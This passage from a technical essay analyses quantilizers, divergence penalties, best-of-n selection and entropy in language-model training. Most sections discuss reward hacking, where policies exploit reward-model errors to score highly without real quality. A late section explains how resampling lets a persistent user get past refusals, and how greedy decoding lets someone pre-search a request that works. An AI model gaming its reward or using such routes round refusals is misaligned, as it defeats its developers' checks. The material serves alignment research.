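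Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily wide if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but no higher true utility than that model.

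Their construction raises the total probability of responses with a reward above t to C/t, for some constant C. Suppose this probability was originally t⁻³, and C is 10. With t = 10,000, the policy produces such responses one time in a thousand, which adds at least 10 to the average reward for a divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, the same rise would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

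A cap rules out this construction, which multiplies some probabilities by a billion at t = 10,000. Quantilizing still doesn't make such a reward model useful. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that draws from the reference policy until the reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the agent's true utility falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. This happens because the highest rewards come almost entirely from errors, so selecting for high reward no longer selects for true utility.

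They also prove a more hopeful result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise true utility to any level. The independence assumption is important. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but noisy and unbiased about mediocre ones. An agent that selects for extremely high rewards then ends up with mediocre responses, because the highest rewards are the result of errors.

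Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was gibberish that a chat model would almost never write, so producing it 1% of the time would move the model 13 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The KL penalty therefore seems to work well against gibberish but poorly against harmful responses that the starting model sometimes produces.

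Earlier experiments found that true quality falls if training goes on too long, even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward models' errors are not independent of true quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

### Stronger penalties on rare actions

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of the proxy's reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In the softmax formula, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5.

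Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a chi-squared penalty. They assume the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and say reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In one of their simulations, the designer wants shorter commutes and rewards average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but the trained cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely.

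Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Take the 1,000 actions with proxy utilities from 1 to 1,000, and let r be 0.9. Drawing from the top quarter gives a proxy gain of 1.30 and a χ² of 3, so the true reward rises by at least 0.60. Drawing from the top 1% gives a proxy gain of only 1.71 and a χ² of 99, and the true reward could fall by as much as 2.9. Even a correlation of 0.9 is therefore no licence to pick from the very top.

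For decisions in sequence, the theorem applies to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on these visits as well as on the action probabilities alone. Here is the true reward in three of their tasks: giving insulin to simulated patients, chatting, and watering tomatoes in a small grid:

| Policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chat model | Tomatoes |
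|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Each of these penalties prevents the worst results. The chi-squared penalty is clearly better than KL only for the tomatoes, and its lead for the chat model is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. For the insulin task, what the penalty applies to matters more, since slightly lower doses at every step can add up to dangerous glucose levels. These figures use the best strength for each penalty, which a designer who can't see the true reward would have to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues find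 that chi-squared penalties and penalties on visits work over a wider range of strengths, which may be the more useful advantage.

KL, chi-squared and the quantilizer's cap all belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α. At α = 1 the divergence is KL, at α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/ρ(a). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the best policy under a limit on this divergence weights each action by

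ρ(a) × (reward − t)^(1/(α − 1))

if the reward is above a threshold t, and gives it no probability otherwise. As α grows, the exponent shrinks to zero and all the actions above the threshold get the same factor, so the policy becomes a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, it becomes the softmax policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a divergence of any order above 1 also limits how far the proxy reward can rise, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. This prevents the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues described, but doesn't ensure that true quality improves.

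They trained a small language model on rewards raised to a high power to make the tails heavy, and scored it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores rose and levelled off. The same thing happened when the model learned to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that needn't mean anything. However, all the orders used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

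### Putting the doubt into the reward

A designer can also guard against reward errors without relying on randomness or a cap. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each response with a probability distribution over its possible rewards. In the cautious version of their method, the agent then maximizes

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × reward)]

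where the average runs over that distribution. When β is close to zero, this is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the lowest possible one. Suppose one response has a reward of exactly 1, while another has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise. The risky response is worth 2.2 on average, 1.8 to this agent at β = 0.1, and −2.7 at β = 1. An agent with β = 1 that always takes the better response therefore avoids the risky one every time, with no entropy at all.

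*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does something similar for systems that generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that looks atypical for the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discourages large gradients during training instead of changing the reward. Used in place of a KL penalty, this method usually did better, most clearly when the reward model was weak.

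These methods show that a system can be protected against a wrong objective without randomizing. But pessimism works only if the system can detect where its reward is unreliable. If the reward model assigns a bad action a high reward with high confidence, the pessimistic agent takes that action every time. The quantilizer's cap still holds because it doesn't depend on the reward model.

### If the reference policy is unsafe

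The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it offers little protection if the reference policy is dangerous. If people cause some disaster once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it as often as once in ten. MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends strongly on the choice of reference policy.

Another worry is that an agent that only needs a good result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do so if its reference policy is very unlikely to hand over control. That was a natural assumption about human behavior in 2016, but if people routinely delegate tasks to AI agents, a reference policy that imitates them will too.

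A designer also can't easily check that a reference policy is safe enough. With q = 0.01, the reference policy's chance of a disaster must be below one in 100 million to keep the quantilizer's chance below one in a million. To show this with 95% confidence by random sampling, someone would have to inspect about 300 million samples without finding a disaster, and be able to recognize one on sight. A reference policy learned from human examples is also likely to be least accurate about very rare actions, whose probabilities the quantilizer may multiply by 100.

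This is a serious objection, but it also applies to KL penalties and plain imitation, and it suggests that designers should focus on making the reference policy safer. If they can remove 99% of the disastrous actions from it, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 becomes about as safe as the original reference policy was, and it still picks from the top 1% of actions.

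## What happens when a random policy is sharpened, resampled or repeated

A quantilizer's cap on harmful actions holds if someone draws one action from it and uses that action. Developers often take a policy's most probable action instead, choose an action by vote among several draws, or score many draws and keep the best. They also run the same policy many times. Any of these steps can remove mistakes but can also undo the protection that the original probabilities gave.

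### Greedy choice and voting

Let three inattentive agents look separately at the same ball under dark glass. Each sees its color correctly with probability 0.731, so a majority vote is right with probability

0.731³ + 3 × 0.731² × 0.269 = 0.822

The same vote hurts the hedger who faces a prize of 2 on black and bets on red with probability 2/3. The majority of three draws picks red with probability 0.741, which lowers the guarantee to less than the 0.60 from always betting on black:

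| | One draw | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive agent: chance of the right color | 0.731 | 0.822 | 0.876 | 1 |
| Hedger: chance of betting on red | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 1 |
| Hedger: guaranteed expected payoff | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.300 |

The inattentive agent would not choose to vote at its own cost of attention, because three looks cost 0.33 and leave a net payoff of 0.49, compared with 0.62 for a single look. Voting is worthwhile for an agent that values the bet more or has a lower cost of attention. The looks also have to be separate, because three bets based on one impression would be identical.

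Voting can even make a noisy agent's choices worse. Take a softmax agent with β = 1 whose reference policy picks the better action, A, only 20% of the time. The agent picks A 40% of the time, a majority vote of three samples picks it 36% of the time, and greedy choice never picks it, because the reference policy's bias against A outweighs A's higher utility.

Lowering the temperature of a language model has a similar effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so lowering T sharpens the reference policy along with the utility. At T = 0.5, the agent above picks A only 32% of the time. If β were doubled instead, it would pick A 65% of the time.

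For a language model, the result of a greedy choice also depends on whether the choice is between single words or complete answers. Suppose a model begins its answer with one word 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten answers. The other 40% of the time, it begins with a different word and always gives the same answer. Taking the most probable word at each step produces an answer that had a 6% chance, even though another had a 40% chance. A vote among sampled complete answers would usually pick the 40% answer.

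### Keeping the best of many draws

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) say in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that developers use such methods throughout the later training of frontier models and when the models answer questions.

Suppose a quantilizer gives the top-ranked action a probability of 0.1, and that action is harmful. If somebody draws 20 times and keeps the action with the highest proxy utility, the harmful one wins whenever it appears, which has probability

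1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The quantilizer limited hidden costs to 100 times those of its reference policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the fact that best-of-n can multiply any response's probability by at most n. Applying best-of-n with n = 20 to the quantilizer's output therefore raises the limit to 2,000 times the reference policy's hidden costs, though in this example they reach only 878 times.

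The benefit of extra draws grows much more slowly than this limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* considers responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve. Even selecting by true reward then gains at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average from n draws. Going from 20 draws to 8,000 raises this maximum from 2.4 to 4.2, while the limit on the increase in a hidden cost grows 400-fold.

### When more draws start to hurt

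In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise and then fall, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

A formula used by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, shows where the turn comes from. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses whose proxy score beats a fraction u of the others. Best-of-n then has an average quality of

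V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model ranks responses perfectly, so that Q(u) = u, except that the top 1% are worthless responses that fool it:

| Number of draws | Chance of picking from the top 1% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

This fault would barely show up in a routine accuracy test, because it affects only one response in a hundred. With 64 draws, it determines almost half of the answers.

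Real reward models don't necessarily fail this way. Gui and colleagues show that drawing more responses keeps helping if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of true quality. Heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the benefit, as in the threshold rule that Kwa and colleagues studied. Even with bell-shaped errors, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick if the errors vary most among bad responses.

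Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. If both follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

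where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, it is about 260. A small difference in spread can therefore change the safe number of draws a lot, so it's risky to copy a setting from one task to another.

The effect of choosing among many responses depends heavily on the reward model that scores them. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer school mathematics questions, and selected whichever of 8,192 responses the reward model scored highest. Compared with a single response, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the smallest of their four reward models (1.4 billion parameters) and rose by 13.1% with the largest (7 billion).

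Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public data in several areas, with 32 responses per question. Failures at the top were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 responses, the clear failure occurred when a reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 draws and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. These results don't rule out failures at thousands of draws, since a fault in the top 0.1% would rarely show up among 32 responses.

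### Selecting without always taking the top

Several methods draw many responses but don't always keep the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses with probabilities given by a softmax of their scores. Huang and colleagues weight each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, which gives the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. With the weakest reward model in the mathematics test, their method gained 0.9% while best-of-n lost 5.6%, but with the strongest one it did slightly worse than best-of-n. They tuned the penalty for their method but not the number of draws for best-of-n, so the comparison favors their method.

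Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-n is better than this suggests. They judge it by how often the chosen response beats a typical one rather than by average reward, and prove that it is close to optimal by this measure if the number of draws is right. Too many draws still cause reward hacking. To prevent this, they take N draws and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and drawing more responses makes it more accurate without making it sharper.

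In the example where the top 1% of responses are worthless, picking at random from the top 10% gives an average quality of about 0.85, however many responses the model writes. Average quality under best-of-n peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 draws, then declines.

Always returning the response ranked 1,000th out of 10,000 also avoids the top, and would give about 0.90 here. But if the worthless 1% were around that rank instead, this rule would usually return a worthless response, while a random pick from the top tenth would return one only about one time in twenty. So the randomness protects someone who knows that a small part of the ranking is faulty but not which part.

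Khalaf and colleagues call their approach hedging, but their algorithm needs a sample of true rewards, or of scores from a much better reward model, to find the best setting. An agent facing ambiguity has neither. In a test on 60,000 responses where the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, the tuned soft rule gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more draws. In experiments with trained reward models, simply choosing the right n also avoided the decline. The gain comes largely from selecting less aggressively, which may or may not require a random final pick.

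### One decision after another

Over twenty separate decisions, the quantilizer also has a 0.88 chance of taking the harmful action at least once. Best-of-20 had nearly the same probability of harm in a single decision. With separate decisions, however, the expected harm is still 100 times the reference policy's, because the quantilizer takes the action twice on average and the reference policy takes it 0.02 times.

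The expected total is the right measure if harms add up. If the first harmful act is irreversible, the right measure is the probability of at least one harmful act. Keeping that probability below 1% over 20 decisions requires a probability of about 0.0005 per decision, which is 1/200 of the quantilizer's.

A cap on each step can also be much weaker than a cap on the whole plan. Suppose a disaster needs two rare steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each one once in a thousand times. A quantilizer that treats each step separately may take each one a tenth of the time. The disaster's probability then rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase. To keep the limit of a 100-fold increase, the designer has to quantilize complete plans.

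A response with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests, so small tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave at that scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a given bad behavior. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

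Greedy choice changes which harmful requests get through. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a user who can resample has an 88% chance of getting it to comply within 20 attempts, but a greedy version always refuses. If the model refuses another request 40% of the time, the greedy version always complies. Greedy choice also makes the model predictable, so somebody with a copy can search in advance for a request that works and then rely on it.

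### Copies that share a seed

When many copies of an agent act at once, it matters whether they make their random draws separately. Computers usually generate these draws from a starting number called a seed, so copies with the same policy, input and seed make the same choice.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the hedger bet on the same ball, and a correct bet pays 1 on red and 2 on black. If each copy randomizes separately, about 667 bet on red and 333 on black. Their average payoff is then about 0.67 whichever ball comes up, an amount a single hedger gets only in expectation. If the copies share a random seed, they all bet on the same color and all receive the same payoff of 0, 1 or 2, though the expected payoff is unchanged.

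A dealer who knows the seed can do more damage, because he can fill the urn against the coming bet. The chance of winning is then 0.3 for either color, and the expected payoff falls to

2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.40

Separate seeds are not always safer. Suppose 20 copies each have a 0.1 chance of a harmful act:

| | Separate draws | Shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful acts | 2 | 2 |
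| Chance of at least one | 88% | 10% |
| Chance that more than half of the copies do it | below one in a million | 10% |

Separate draws are much better when the harm comes from many copies doing the same thing, as when trading agents all sell at once, but a shared seed is better when one act is enough to cause a disaster. A developer who wants copies to diversify therefore has to know how the harms from different copies combine.

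### Dividing people between treatments

*Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Charles Manski, 2025) studies planners who decide for a whole population. When nobody knows which treatment is best, a planner can give one treatment to some people and the alternative to others. Manski uses minimax regret, the rule Savage suggested, to choose the proportions.

Suppose an established drug cures half of patients and a new drug cures somewhere between 30% and 90%. If a fraction d of patients gets the new drug, the largest possible regret is

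- 0.4 × (1 − d), if the new drug cures 90%
- 0.2 × d, if it cures 30%.

The two regrets are equal at d = 2/3, where the planner's regret is at most 0.13 cures per patient. Giving everyone the old drug risks a regret of 0.40, and giving everyone the new one risks 0.20. Wald's rule would give everyone the old drug, since its guaranteed cure rate is higher than that of any mixture.

Tossing one weighted coin for the entire population has the same expected regret, but everyone then gets the same drug. This is equivalent to using a shared seed. Giving everyone the same drug would matter more to a planner who minds one large regret more than several small ones. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) justifies dividing the population for planners whose criterion is not linear in regret.

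Diversifying also lets the planner learn, which a single toss for everyone prevents. When groups of patients arrive one after another, the planner can use results from earlier groups to guide the treatment of later ones, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. He also considers the objection that a society may prefer to treat equal people equally. It would also apply to an AI service that gives different advice to people with the same problem.

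The planner can get the right proportions without randomness. A list that assigns two patients in three to the new drug does so more exactly than drawing at random for each patient, though randomizing the list makes it easier to compare the drugs afterwards. Separate random draws are a convenient way for AI copies that can't communicate to get roughly the right split.

### The price of a rare bad draw

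Some harmful actions are no surprise to the agent. The utility function already ranks them last, but a softmax policy still takes them occasionally. Suppose the reference policy takes such an action once in a thousand times, and its utility is lower than that of every other action by Δ. The softmax agent's expected loss is then about

0.001 × Δ × exp(−βΔ)

This is largest when Δ = 1/β. With β = 1 it is at most 0.0004, because the agent takes worse actions much less often. If the utility function includes the full harm of bad actions, rare bad draws hardly matter.

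They matter if the utility function understates the loss from an action, even when it ranks the actions correctly. With β = 1, suppose the lowest reward on the scale is 5 units below the rewards for the other actions, but the action given that reward really causes a loss of 1,000,000. The agent takes it about 6.7 times in a million decisions, so its expected loss is 6.7 per decision, more than the whole range of the scale.

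Raising β to 3 would cut this loss to 0.0003, but it would also make the agent more likely to choose the actions with the highest proxy utility, where hidden harms do the most damage. With the 1,000 actions from the search example, increasing β from 5 to 10 raises the top action's probability from 13% to 96%. Sharpening therefore reduces the risk from harmful actions with low proxy utility but increases the risk from those with high proxy utility.

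It is simpler to remove the known bad action from the reference policy, which sets its probability to zero at any β.

Language models need particular care because they make a choice at every token. If each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of sending the answer off course, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 tokens is about 10%. Some samplers therefore discard the least likely tokens before each draw. This works if the discarded tokens are mostly mistakes, but it can also remove good, unusual answers, and it doesn't prevent harmful continuations to which the model assigns a high probability.

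### Entropy lost in training

A policy may lose most of its randomness during training, before anyone chooses how to sample from it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy drops sharply early in reinforcement learning unless developers intervene. Across eleven models trained without a KL penalty, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

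They fit the relationship between entropy H and performance R with

R = −a exp(H) + b

The term exp(H) is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between, which is 2 for a fair coin and 1 for a deterministic policy. In this formula, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces actions that are already likely. Rewarding a rare action would raise entropy, but this happens less often.

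The formula describes one way of training and need not hold for others. Cui and colleagues also tried limiting the updates that reduce entropy most. They report in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, that one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times higher. That version raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues likewise kept a smaller model's entropy near its starting level while its performance continued to improve.

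Jin and colleagues also found that the model became overconfident as it lost entropy. Training made it assign higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. The overconfidence worsened when they pushed entropy down further and improved when they pushed it up. Overconfidence is a problem for voting because the model may give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement then looks like evidence that the answer is right.

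Evidence linking entropy to safety is limited. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that low entropy makes models exploit a reward model more. They trained three versions of a language model with penalties of different strengths for deviating from its reference policy, then trained each version further on a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146.

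But the three models' entropies were almost identical before the second stage, at 0.81 to 0.82, so entropy can hardly explain such a large difference. The proof sketch for the claim that a stronger penalty lowers entropy implies the opposite. And with only three conditions, the predicted ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) reports the opposite association. Models trained to refuse harmful requests do so with low entropy, because they refused many times in training, while their harmful responses have higher entropy. The paper proposes using this difference to train models to favor the responses they are most confident in. That should work only if the model is already confident in the safe response, since the same training would also strengthen a confident harmful response. The finding also suggests that raising entropy to encourage exploration could make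 a user who keeps trying more likely to get a harmful answer, if the extra randomness spreads to refusals.
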